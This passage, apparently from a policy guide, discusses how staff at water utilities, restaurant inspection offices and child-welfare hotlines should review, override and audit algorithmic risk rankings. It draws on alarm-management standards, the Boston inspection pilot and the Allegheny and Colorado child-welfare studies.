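The engineer opens the work orders and finds that a contractor's excavator caused two of the main's three breaks. She rates the main "medium" because the pipe itself has failed only once. The software then shows that it ranked the main 46th, mostly because of the three recent breaks, so she can see why its rank differs from her rating. She asks for a new score that leaves out the two accidents before she decides. If she had seen the rank first, she might have found three breaks on file and not checked what caused them.

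This takes perhaps four minutes per main, or a little over three hours for the 50 mains near the cut-off. The other mains can have a shorter screen. A restaurant inspection needs different fields, but the supervisor should likewise see recent complaints before the score.

### How many flags a person can handle

A flag marks something for staff to check, such as a missing date or a sudden jump in risk. Each flag may be sensible, but checking them all can take more time than staff have. Operators in refinery and power plant control rooms have dealt with this problem for decades.

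On July 24, 1994, lightning severely disrupted the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. For several hours, operators faced an alarm every two or three seconds, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. They failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled and led to an explosion. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had 275 alarms to recognize, acknowledge and act on. In the plant's main control system, 87% of the alarms were high priority, according to Yokogawa's *Too Much Information*, so the label did little to help operators choose which to answer first.

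Two documents now guide much of the industry: the American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives their recommended figures for each operator's console:

| Measure | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Average rate in normal operation | About 1 alarm every 10 minutes; more than 2 is poor |
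| Peak rate | No more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
| Time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% |
| Share of each priority | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |
| Alarms that stay on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) |

An alarm flood starts when there are more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes and ends when there are fewer than five in 10 minutes. The average rate gives an operator about 10 minutes to assess a problem, act and see whether the action worked. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering notes that operators can handle several simple alarms in that time, such as a pump that needs restarting, but perhaps only a few complicated ones in an hour.

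ABB, which sells control systems, calls EEMUA's figures rough estimates that each control room has to adapt. But according to its competitor Emerson, the targets in a typical alarm report are based on EEMUA's and often copied directly. The IChemE Safety Centre based its table on editions that were current in 2021, so a control room should check the newer fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), before adopting any of the numbers. Much of the guidance can apply in other sectors with suitable interpretation, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

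A city should copy the method but work out its own numbers. If an inspection supervisor has an hour a day for flags and each takes six minutes, she can handle ten. If the software sends her 40, she must either spend 90 seconds on each or ignore 30. Under the control-room shares, two of the 40 would be high priority, six medium and 32 low. She could handle the first eight in 48 minutes and leave the low-priority ones for a weekly review.

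Finding out where the flags come from also helps. HPOG, which publishes advice on human performance for the oil and gas industry, describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity. One of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the average alarm rate by 26% and the number of permanently lit alarms from 30 to eight. In a pipe ranking, 600 flags for missing installation dates are one job for the records office, and an engineer shouldn't have to click through them.

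Control rooms also let operators "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. A supervisor could do the same with a flag about a restaurant that is closed for repairs until March. The flag should come back automatically in March.

### Laboratory volunteers and experienced staff

Much of the research on these displays uses students or online volunteers who have no stake in the decision and never see the same case again. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but warn that experiments may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. A water engineer, by contrast, works with the same ranking for years, can phone a foreman and may have to explain a burst pipe to the board.

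Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands that came closer to this setting. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert, and a second experiment with 904 people had the same result.

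The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found that participants deferred no more to the algorithm than to the expert, but this time the stereotype made no clear difference. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

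These results are only mildly reassuring, because the experiments compared an algorithm's advice with an expert's and people may follow both too readily. The stereotype result also suggests leaving a restaurant owner's name off the screen until the supervisor assigns the inspection, since she doesn't need it to judge the risk score.

Experienced staff can still be swayed by the software, as the pathology experts were, but experience can also lead them to rely on it too little. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. An engineer with 20 years on the job may be right to trust her knowledge of the streets, but she has probably never seen a count of how often her predictions came true. The utility could show her that count beside the software's once enough of the mains she has judged have either broken or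 lasted the full three years.

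## Rules for departing from the list

An engineer who has read the file and still disagrees with a main's rank can override it. But if the utility can inspect only 100 segments, each one she adds pushes another off the list. She will soon learn whether the segment she added had a defect, but usually nobody inspects the one she removed. Staff can therefore make a list worse for years while believing they are improving it.

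### The arithmetic of a swap

The utility in the earlier example inspects the top 100 segments in its ranking and finds 40 defects. Suppose its engineers replace 20 of the 100 with segments of their own choice. If the removed segments have a hit rate of 40% and the added ones 25%, the utility misses 8 defects and finds 5 others, so its total falls from 40 to 37.

Now suppose the engineers know something that the software doesn't, so that only 10% of the segments they remove have a defect, compared with 50% of those they add. The utility misses 2 defects, finds 10 others and ends up with 48. In both cases:

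change in defects found = items swapped × (hit rate of added items − hit rate of removed items)

In the first case, the engineers' picks had serious defects no more often than the segments they replaced. The engineers could easily think they had done well, because their picks had serious defects at two and a half times the 10% rate across the utility's 1,000 segments. To compare the picks with the segments they replaced, the utility has to inspect some of the removed segments anyway, as part of its audits.

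Twenty swaps are also too few to judge anyone by. A gap of eight defects would be much harder to explain by luck than a gap of three. A gap of three could easily be luck, so a manager should add up the results of several inspection rounds before telling the engineers to stop.

A swap that finds fewer defects can still be worthwhile if those defects are worse. If the 5 defects found would have cost $100,000 each and the 8 missed would have cost $50,000 each, the engineers prevented $500,000 of damage instead of $400,000. But they should have to give severity as their reason when they make the swap, because people can justify almost any choice afterwards.

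### Boston's restaurant inspectors

In February and March 2016, Boston tested its inspectors' choices against two algorithms. The city had 20 to 30 inspectors, who were supposed to visit every restaurant in their area at least twice a year but reached only 40% of them. They gave 1 point for a minor violation such as standing water, 2 for a critical one such as fruit flies, and 5 for a direct risk of food-borne illness, such as poor refrigeration.

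The test covered four periods of about two weeks. Before each one, the head inspector asked the inspectors to rank restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. The city's data team then made two more rankings. The simple one used each restaurant's average number of past violations. The complex one used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on past inspections and Yelp data. The model was one of the winners of a public contest that more than 700 people had signed up for.

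The data team took the top restaurants from all three rankings, removed duplicates and shuffled the rest into one list for each inspector. Managers presented it as a "new way of doing inspections" and asked inspectors to work through it in order. Inspectors knew that the team had used data to add restaurants to their own choices, but nobody told them an algorithm had picked the added ones.

The table gives results for restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20, according to *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a working paper on the pilot by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues.

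| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share visited | Average violation points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Complex algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| More than one method | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

The restaurants the algorithms picked averaged about five more points than those the inspectors picked, or one additional serious violation per restaurant. The simple algorithm did about as well as the complex one, although the sample was small enough that the true difference could be nearly four points in either direction. A clerk with a spreadsheet could have produced most of the improvement, as with pipe breaks in Syracuse.

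If the inspectors had followed the shuffled order, they would have visited roughly 42% of the restaurants in each row. Instead, they visited their own picks about twice as often as the algorithms' picks, and nearly every inspector favored his or her own. They visited only 30% of the restaurants that more than one method had ranked highly, and those restaurants turned out to have the most violations.

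An earlier draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), analyzed the same pilot somewhat differently. In that analysis, the inspectors' picks averaged 8.2 points, and the algorithms' picks averaged 4 to 4.5 more. Inspectors visited 61% of their own picks, compared with 31% and 32% of the algorithms' picks. The pattern is the same in both versions, though the figures depend on how the researchers grouped the restaurants.

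### Why the inspectors skipped the algorithms' picks

The inspectors may have had good reasons that a count of violations doesn't capture. When the city asked, they most often said that the list ignored distance and that they had tried to visit nearby restaurants. But the researchers found that inspectors often went next to a restaurant that was farther away than one of the algorithms' unvisited picks.

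It's also unclear whether the inspectors were catching up on overdue visits. The restaurants they ranked highly had gone an average of 181 days without an inspection, compared with 165 for the simple algorithm's picks and 153 for the complex one's, but those differences could be chance. The inspectors weren't giving up some violations to find more serious ones, since the algorithms' picks had slightly more violations at every level of severity. Their picks also weren't noticeably more popular with Yelp users, a difference that might have justified visiting them first.

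The most plausible explanation is that inspectors relied on rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors expected more violations at chains, seafood restaurants, cheap restaurants and older businesses. The inspectors' picks had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the two algorithms' picks. The other differences were small, so this evidence is only suggestive. But an inspector who skips a new restaurant because old ones are usually worse is replacing the algorithm's prediction with one that uses less data, rather than adding a fact the algorithm lacked.

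Algorithm aversion is a weaker explanation, because the city hadn't mentioned an algorithm and the inspectors were reportedly enthusiastic about using data. Friendships with owners also probably don't explain much, since the city moves inspectors to a new area every two years.

The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023), is slightly more favorable to the inspectors. It reports that they overrode the recommendations partly to serve the department's other aims, but without substantially advancing those aims overall. So an inspector may well have been trying to save driving time, even if he didn't save much.

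The pilot has some serious limits. Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and nobody knows how clean the others were. If the inspectors could tell which of the algorithms' picks were the dirtiest and went to those, the real gap is smaller than five points. Glaeser and colleagues checked for this and found that the visited algorithm picks weren't ranked higher than the visited inspector picks. That makes this less likely, but an inspector could have used knowledge that no ranking contained. The comparison also rests on just 57 visits to restaurants that only one of the algorithms had chosen.

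The lists were also far too long to finish, so inspectors had to skip most of the restaurants whatever they thought of them. The city changed how it built the lists halfway through for this reason. The inspectors had also ranked restaurants by the order they intended to visit them, which isn't quite the same as predicting violations. Chicago's experience suggests that a history of violations partly reflects how strict the previous inspector was.

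The Boston case is therefore good evidence that staff can waste a useful ranking when they choose freely, but it is a weaker guide to how much of the benefit they lose. The city kept exploring targeting for a few years, then returned to scheduling visits by legal requirements and complaints.

### What other departments do

The researchers also interviewed other inspection departments, 29 for the working paper and 55 by publication. Every one gave inspectors considerable freedom to choose. Of the first 29, 22 were behind on their inspections, but only seven used data-driven algorithms to guide them. The departments that had tried more complex methods had all gone back to simpler ones. Many of the others thought they had too little data to begin, although every department had its own inspection history, which was all that Boston's simple algorithm needed.

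One department surveyed its 36 inspectors and found that 39% had never used the algorithm's recommendations and only four used them every week. Most of those who did use them looked monthly, quarterly or when they changed districts. A department can't really say that its ranking has failed when so few inspectors use it often.

Managers gave some good arguments for letting inspectors choose. One said that restaurants near a baseball stadium get busier when the season starts and may fall behind on hygiene, which software might miss. The department could instead add the baseball calendar to the ranking, so that the benefit doesn't depend on which inspector has the stadium district. Two departments said that some freedom also protects inspectors from burnout. A hit rate doesn't measure burnout, and a manager who removes all choice to find a few more violations may lose experienced staff.

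### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff did much better at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which Ben Green cites as a counterexample to his own pessimistic view. Workers there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. If it estimates a very high risk that a child will later be removed from home, a worker who decides against investigating needs a supervisor's approval.

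The county later discovered that the software sometimes retrieved zeros instead of a family's past cases, so workers saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even where rejecting its advice required a supervisor's approval.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later and longer study by the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, covers 10,946 calls up to December 2017 in which workers saw a score and had a choice. The score was too low in about 53% of them, too high in 24% and correct in 22%. Most scores were close to the right value, but the software failed to flag 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have required a supervisor's approval to close without an investigation.

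Workers sent these high-risk calls for investigation at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. The odds that they would investigate a call were about 70% higher if its score was too low than if it had the same true risk and a correct score. When they investigated the calls with scores that were too low, the county was more likely to offer the family services or reopen an old case, which suggests that the workers were right.

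The workers did take the software into account. After it arrived, they investigated 77% of the highest-risk calls, up from 65%, and 49% of other calls, down from 61%. Their decisions also produced a smaller racial gap than the software alone would have. At the same overall rate of investigation, the software would have selected 66% of calls involving Black children and 51% of the rest, while the workers selected 62% and 53%.

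Because the fault didn't occur at random, the study can't measure how often workers noticed an error. Families with missing history may have been at greater risk in ways that were obvious on the phone, and workers may have reacted to that without suspecting the score. The study does show that workers used other evidence and didn't just follow the score.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest some reasons. Workers had heard the call, and they could open the county's original records, where the family's history was still correct. Many had also done the job before the software arrived, so they knew how to read those records. The screen gave no explanation for the score. An explanation might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the original records.

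The hotline workers had current information about a particular child, while Boston's inspectors seem to have relied mostly on general beliefs about types of restaurants. Offices should make it easy for staff to override the ranking because of a specific fact, and should test overrides based on general beliefs more carefully.

### Which reasons count

A valid reason should refer to this particular item and, where possible, to something a colleague can check. GovTech's *Analytics with a Side of Discretion* called for governments to build "documented exceptions" into data-led health inspections. Six codes are probably enough to document most of them:

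| Code | Example | What staff record | Second person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | The restaurant closed in March | A link to the license or a photograph | No |
| New information | A crew saw heavy corrosion last week | The date and who reported it | No |
| Legal or safety duty | An inspection deadline falls on Friday | The rule and the deadline | No |
| Work can't happen now | Another contractor has closed the street | The date when crews can return | If a failure could seriously hurt people |
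| Saves a trip or a dig | The city will repave the street next year | The saving, and which item has to wait | If the waiting item could seriously hurt people |
| Professional judgment | The engineer distrusts the rank but can't document why | One sentence | If she removes an item that could seriously hurt people |

The menu of reasons for departing from the list should include professional judgment. An experienced engineer sometimes notices a real problem before she can explain it, and if no reason on the menu fits, she will choose a false one. It is better to record hunches as such and check how often they turn out to be right.

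Inspectors shouldn't depart from the list for other reasons. A restaurant owner's complaint about being inspected too often provides little information about the kitchen. The same is true of a councillor's phone call, unless it contains new information about the building. An inspector also shouldn't skip the next restaurant just because the last two were clean.

Staff need separate reasons for removing an item and for choosing its replacement. In the earlier screen example, an engineer found that an excavator had caused two of the three breaks on Elm Street. If the new score puts that main below the cut-off, she has good reason to take it off the list, and the main ranked 51st should replace it. If she wants the main ranked 140th instead, she needs a reason for that choice too. Otherwise, staff could use a sound correction to hide an unrelated preference.

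The codes also show which overrides help. Suppose engineers make 20 swaps, ten because of wrong records and ten on professional judgment. The first ten remove 1 defect from the list and add 5, while the other ten remove 5 and add 1. The list still has 40 defects in total, so a manager looking only at that figure would conclude that overrides make no difference. With the codes, she can see that the swaps made because of wrong records gained four defects and those made on professional judgment lost four.

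Ten swaps of each kind would again be too few to support a conclusion, but the manager would know what to watch. She can also use the codes to improve the ranking. If inspectors report 30 closed restaurants a month, the department should connect the list to its license records so the inspectors don't have to keep making the same correction.

Choosing from a menu of six codes takes a few seconds, which is one reason to keep the menu short. If staff often add "other" in the comments, the codes probably don't fit the work. If one person gives the same code for everything, a manager should ask to see some of the evidence but shouldn't assume cheating, since that person may have the district with the worst records.

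### Making it equally easy to accept and reject

Even when the accept and reject buttons take equal effort to use, the procedure around them can push staff towards accepting the AI's ranking. If accepting a rank takes five seconds and rejecting it means filling in a form, finding the supervisor and waiting until the next day, a busy engineer will keep her doubts to herself. If she doubted the ranks of 20 mains and each rejection took six minutes, rejecting them all would take two hours.

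Boston had the opposite problem. Inspectors could skip a restaurant without saying why. The department had a record of their visits, but no record of their reasons until somebody asked after the pilot. By then, the inspectors may have remembered their reasons as better than they were.

The software can detect such silent overrides by comparing the completed work with the list. If an inspector visited the restaurant ranked 30th but skipped the one ranked 12th, he departed from the ranking and should choose a code. If he did the first 25 in order and ran out of time, he overrode nothing and doesn't need to explain the rest. This works only if the list is about as long as the available time allows. On a list three times that long, like Boston's, nearly every inspector would have dozens of skipped visits to explain.

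The comparison should allow for sensible routes. A supervisor could treat the day's ten visits as a group, let inspectors do them in any order without giving a reason, and ask for a code only when someone replaces a restaurant in the group with one from outside it. Better still, the software can include travel time when it builds the route, as New York's business-inspection tool does. Inspectors then have less need to override the list because of distance, and a manager can check whether those who still do so drive less.

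The codes for accepting could be "checked the records", "saw the site" and "no reason to disagree". The last is a good answer for many routine items. But if an engineer gives it for every main that serves a hospital, her manager knows that nobody has checked those mains.

### When a second person must agree

At the Allegheny hotline, a worker could order an investigation on her own but needed a supervisor's approval to turn down a call that the software had flagged. That rule makes sense when failing to investigate could leave a child in danger, even though an unnecessary investigation also harms a family.

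The evidence on how requiring approval affects staff is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers still resisted wrong scores when they needed approval. The later study found 41 calls that the software had wrongly flagged as needing approval. Workers seemed to investigate these more often than similar calls, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. With so few calls, this is only a hint that some workers may have gone along with the software to avoid asking a supervisor.

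A utility can use the same approach for its most dangerous mains. Removing one from the list on a hunch, or delaying its inspection, should require a second engineer's agreement. Adding a main shouldn't require it unless another dangerous main gets pushed off the list. Corrections that anyone can verify, such as removing a restaurant that has closed, shouldn't need approval.

The second engineer needs the file as well as her colleague's conclusion, or she will only be approving his summary. In the few most serious cases, she should read the file before his reason. She should also be free to disagree with him, which may be difficult if he writes her performance review. A trial in child protection has tested decisions by whole teams, but one colleague is enough for most pipe overrides.

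Requiring approval for overrides also makes it harder to disagree with the software than to agree with it. One remedy is for the second engineer to check some acceptances too. For every override she reviews, she could review one dangerous main just below the cut-off that her colleague left where the software put it. If an inspection round has six overrides for her to review and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing them and six acceptances takes two hours. The engineers then know that they may have to discuss their decisions even when they agree with the software.

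The rule also has to cover requests that get no reply. If an engineer asks to take a dangerous main off the list and hears nothing within two working days, the main should stay on. Emergencies are handled outside the ranking, so they don't wait for this process.

If the two engineers still disagree, their manager decides and records both views. She shouldn't average the software's rank with theirs. Moving a main from 10th to 60th because one engineer wanted 10th and the other 110th would give it a position that nobody has a reason for, and would still put it below a cut-off of 50.

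### Whether to cap overrides

Some programs, such as New York's Homebase, limit how many overrides staff may make. A cap is easy to enforce and stops staff from replacing the whole list with their own. But every override counts equally toward the cap, so correcting a closed restaurant's record could use up as much of it as acting on a hunch.

In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) worked out how a person should use a limited number of overrides. In their model, two households compete in each period for one place in transitional housing. The standing rule gives the place to the household that is worse off. The caseworker can give it to the other household if that one would benefit more, but she has only a fixed number of these overrides for all the periods.

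Her best strategy is to use an override only if the gain now exceeds what she could expect to gain by saving it. With one override and two periods left, that threshold is the average gain from using it in the last period. The threshold changes as time passes and as she uses up her allowance.

How readily a supervisor should save an override for later depends on how the gains vary. Suppose she has one override left for two weeks, and each week it would find either 4 or 6 extra violations, with equal probability. Waiting yields 5 on average, so she should use the override in the first week only if it would find 6, which happens half the time. Now suppose it would find 1 extra violation with 90% probability and 41 with 10% probability. Waiting still yields 5 on average, but she should use the override in the first week only if it would find 41, which happens 10% of the time.

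Doubling all the gains would double the threshold too, so she would act equally often. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for many common distributions, only the shape of the distribution matters, not its size. Staff should use their overrides fairly early if most gains are similar, and save some if a few gains are enormous.

The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, using a baseline rule reconstructed from past assignments. Caseworkers departed from this rule more often on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. They also shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when people had recently moved out of it. These patterns are consistent with caseworkers rationing a limited allowance, but the researchers acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same timing.

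The model can't be used to decide whether a city should cap overrides. It assumes a caseworker who knows exactly how much each override would gain and never makes a mistake, so allowing her more overrides can never make the result worse. Real cities consider caps because some overrides do make things worse, as Boston's probably did. The model is more useful as a warning that a cap would force even a perfect decision-maker to give up some worthwhile overrides.

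That warning matters most for pipes. Most overrides of a pipe ranking gain little, but one could prevent a break that cuts off a hospital's water. An engineer with five overrides a year might use the last one in June and have none left when a crew finds a badly corroded main in October. A more careful engineer might leave a moderately dangerous main alone in March in case she needs the override later. Overrides in restaurant inspections tend to bring many small gains, so a weekly limit would do less damage there.

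A better rule would leave the first five codes uncapped and set a review limit for professional judgment. For example, once an engineer has used that code for five of the 100 segments in a round, her manager would discuss any further ones with her before crews start work. She could still make those overrides after the discussion. The limit of five is arbitrary, and the utility should change it as results come in. If crews find more defects in the segments she chooses than in the ones they replace, she should get a higher limit.

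If they find fewer after several rounds, the manager could lower the engineer's limit to two. The engineer would keep full authority to correct the facts, and she could still act on a hunch about a dangerous main if a second engineer agreed.

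## Staffing, time and responsibility

A second engineer can only check an override properly if she has time to read the file and is free to reject it. Managers settle both in advance, when they decide how many people to hire and how to judge their work. The best evidence that staff can use their authority well comes from child protection, where a Colorado county tested a risk score that its teams were free to ignore.

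### The Colorado trial

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect in the county, a hotline worker writes down the allegation. A team usually meets the next weekday morning to decide whether to send an investigator, which it does in about 30% of cases. Each team has about five people, including at least one supervisor, drawn from a pool of about 170.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) randomly divided families into two groups between November 2020 and March 2022. The team could look up a risk score from 1 to 20 for each child in one group, while the software showed no score for children in the other. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group. The trial covered 4,681 children.

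The score predicted whether the county would place a child in foster care within two years. The chance was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The software relied mostly on the family's history with the agency, which staff could look up themselves. It didn't use the new allegation, which the team read aloud before opening the score. The members then talked until they all agreed. Nobody faced consequences for ignoring the score, but the teams' notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

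Teams with the score investigated about as many families as teams without it, but the children they handled later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The p-value was 0.068, just missing the usual 5% standard, and the true effect could plausibly range from a 43% drop to a 2% rise. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit that can point to maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

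The share of children with the most extreme values on that index fell by 60%, although the researchers hadn't registered this test in advance. They found no clear change in foster-care placements or in new reports about the same families.

Software downtime provided evidence that supports the view that the score itself made the difference. For 11% of the children in the first group, staff tried to open the score but couldn't because the software was temporarily unavailable. Those children did about as well as the group without scores. One of the tool's developers helps lead the research program that produced the study, so an independent repeat would be useful, but the hospital records came from outside both the agency and the developers.

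### What the teams did with the score

The teams chose differently among children with similar scores, but didn't send more investigators to children with high scores. When the team had seen a score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The children those teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterward.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff from piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for the new allegation. The meeting notes fit this explanation. Teams with the score mentioned siblings and custody more often. For children with higher scores, they also used words such as "new" and "prior" more often, which suggests they were comparing the allegation with the past.

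The software estimated how much danger a child was in, but staff may also have considered whether another investigation would help. Within the past year, the county had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so one more visit might have added little. Similarly, an engineer might leave a risky main off this month's inspection list because a crew inspected it last month.

### Comparing the teams with the score alone

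The county couldn't legally let the score decide by itself. State law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history, and a high score isn't sufficient grounds for one. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the score alone had decided. They took the children whose teams didn't have the scores, treated the 30% with the highest scores as those who would have been investigated, and compared this with what staff had done.

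| | Software would have investigated | Software would not have investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Staff investigated | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have done just as well without a visit |
| Staff did not investigate | Reduce the child's later harm by an assumed benefit | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right favors the software, because it treats every visit that staff made against the score as unnecessary. For the bottom left, the researchers tried a range of values for how much a visit helps, since nobody knows the true figure. Within the range they consider realistic, teams with the score did better on average than the score alone, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

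The estimate suggests that the score alone wouldn't have clearly beaten the teams, even under an assumption that favored the score. The study's abstract goes further, claiming that people and software together would outperform automation. The more modest result is still better than the usual one in Vaccaro and colleagues' review, where adding a person to an accurate system tended to make its decisions worse.

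A second calculation examined whether the county should require an investigation for every child with a top score. Among children who scored 20 but weren't investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had no score, but only 0.1 above when it did. Teams with the score had apparently already found most of the children such a rule would protect. Relying on the score alone would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign that this would have reduced harm to their children.

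### From children to pipes and restaurants

The Colorado teams had important information that the score left out, because a caller had just described what was happening to the child. A city's repair desk is in a similar position when a resident reports water bubbling up through the pavement and software can summarize the street's past leaks. The clerk should read the resident's report before the score, as the teams did.

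Restaurant complaints also bring fresh information, but a routine inspection often doesn't. An engineer reviewing pipe replacements may have nothing new to add unless a crew has been on the street recently. The trial therefore gives little reason to expect five engineers looking at the same old records to improve a pipe ranking.

The county kept the score narrow, partly to remind staff that their own knowledge mattered. Grimon and Mills suggest that limiting the information given to the software could help people work well with it. That seems a poor idea for pipes, because leaving out soil data would make the ranking worse for an uncertain benefit. A utility can get a similar division of labor by showing engineers information the model can't process, such as a foreman's comments or photographs of a trench.

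Pipe engineers also wait much longer to learn whether they were right. The trial could compare hospital visits within months, while a utility may need several years of data on pipe breaks to see whether its reviews help.

### One reviewer or a team

Teams made every decision in the trial, so the trial can't show whether one person using the same score would have done as well. Most teams had four to six members. The estimated benefit was greater in larger teams, but the difference could be due to chance.

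Team review takes a lot of staff time. If five people discuss a main for 15 minutes, they use 75 minutes of staff time. Reviewing the 50 mains near the cut-off this way would take more than 62 hours, compared with a little over three hours for one engineer. A utility could keep team review for the few mains whose failure would be most serious. If there are eight, the meetings would take two hours and use ten hours of staff time.

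The members should know different things. An engineer, a crew foreman and someone who knows about planned roadworks will probably notice more than five engineers reading the same file would. Each member should write down a judgment before anyone speaks, because junior staff may otherwise wait to hear what the chief engineer thinks. Someone then shows the score, and the members discuss the cases where the judgments differ.

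Colorado's rule that everyone had to agree can protect a lone doubter, but it can also pressure her to give in so the meeting can end. For a pipe ranking, a time limit may be better, after which the decision-maker decides and records any disagreement. One person should answer for the result even when five discussed it. Otherwise, each may assume another has checked the soil report.

### How many reviews fit in a shift

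A manager can calculate whether staff have time to decide:

reviews per shift = minutes left after other duties ÷ minutes per review

Suppose a supervisor works eight hours, or 480 minutes. Breaks take 60, and calls, meetings and urgent jobs take 180, which leaves 240 minutes for reviews.

| Time per review | Reviews in 240 minutes | What she can do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 960 | Recognize a name |
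| 1 minute | 240 | Read one screen |
| 4 minutes | 60 | Open two or three records |
| 15 minutes | 16 | Phone a foreman and compare alternatives |

Before choosing a row, the manager should time real reviews, including the wait for old documents to open. An average can also mislead. In Colorado, about a quarter of the discussions took 15 minutes or more. A supervisor with 18 six-minute reviews and six 20-minute reviews needs 228 minutes. If her manager allowed six minutes for each, she would have 144 minutes and would probably make up the difference by cutting short the six difficult reviews.

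The longest reviews may matter most. Nearly all the benefit that Grimon and Mills measured came from complex cases, including those with long discussions. These cases took longer because they were hard, so stretching a simple review to 15 minutes wouldn't necessarily help. But a supervisor needs enough time to spend 20 minutes on a difficult case without rushing the next three.

A department can use the same arithmetic to tell when it needs more staff. If the software's daily list grows from 60 four-minute reviews to 120, the reviews take 480 minutes, which is two people's review time. The department can add a reviewer, shorten the list, or let a manager sign off on more of the low-consequence items as a group. If it does none of these, it should stop telling residents that staff review every item.

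A supervisor who is on vacation for 35 of 250 working days leaves 14% of the reviews to someone else. Her deputy needs the same account permissions and the same 240 minutes for reviews, and shouldn't have to fit them around a full day of his own work.

### Keeping reviews separate from output targets

Suppose an inspection office has to complete 80 visits a day. The supervisor spends 20 minutes on a doubtful file, so an inspector leaves late and the office finishes 79. If the supervisor's yearly appraisal counts only visits, she has a good reason not to open the next doubtful file.

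It would be better for a manager other than the supervisor to answer for the number of visits. The supervisor's appraisal could be based on whether, in a sample of her decisions, she checked the relevant records and gave sound reasons. A utility with six engineers may be too small to separate the jobs completely, but it can at least count reviews as output, since 60 careful reviews are half a day's work for an engineer even if no crew is sent out.

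Managers shouldn't set a target for overrides. If staff have to agree with the ranking 95% of the time, an engineer who has already overridden 5% of the items will keep quiet about the next error. If they have to override at least 5%, somebody will make pointless swaps in the last week of the month to reach the target. The same problem arises if a supplier is paid more when staff accept more of its recommendations.

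### Who may change the weights and the model

Whoever proposes a change to the weights or the model shouldn't be the only person to test and approve it, because changing a weight could move 300 mains on the list, while an engineer needs a written reason to move even one. An analyst can rerun the list with the proposed change and show which items would cross the cut-off. The board then approves changes to the weights, and the chief engineer approves changes to the model.

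Durham County's *AI Governance Framework* (2025) requires an equity review of every AI use before deployment. A North Carolina utility that followed the county's example would need to repeat the review after a large change in the weights, because the new weights would produce a different list from the one reviewed.

Suppliers also need limits. A supplier may retrain its model with new records every quarter, and each new version can change the order of the list even when the pipes have not changed. The contract could require 30 days' notice and a comparison of the old and new lists. If 12 mains cross the cut-off, an engineer who spends four minutes on each can check them all in 48 minutes. The utility should be able to refuse the new version and keep using the old one while it asks questions. The supplier can fix an urgent security problem at once if it then reruns the list and shows that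 no rank has changed.

The Colorado arrangement gave the public agencies some control. The software ran on state servers to protect families' privacy. The full list of data the model could draw on was public, but the developers and the county had agreed not to disclose which items the final version used. A utility should ask for more disclosure than that, because an engineer can't easily challenge a rank if she doesn't know whether the software used soil data.

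Mistakes by a supplier are also easier to fix when someone else can inspect the work. In the trial, the organization that ran the software made a coding error that affected how it assigned a small number of children to the two groups. Grimon and Mills had the assignment records, so they could correct for the error in their analysis. To do the same, a utility would need a saved copy of each list, along with the model version and weights used to produce it.

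### Blaming the last person in the chain

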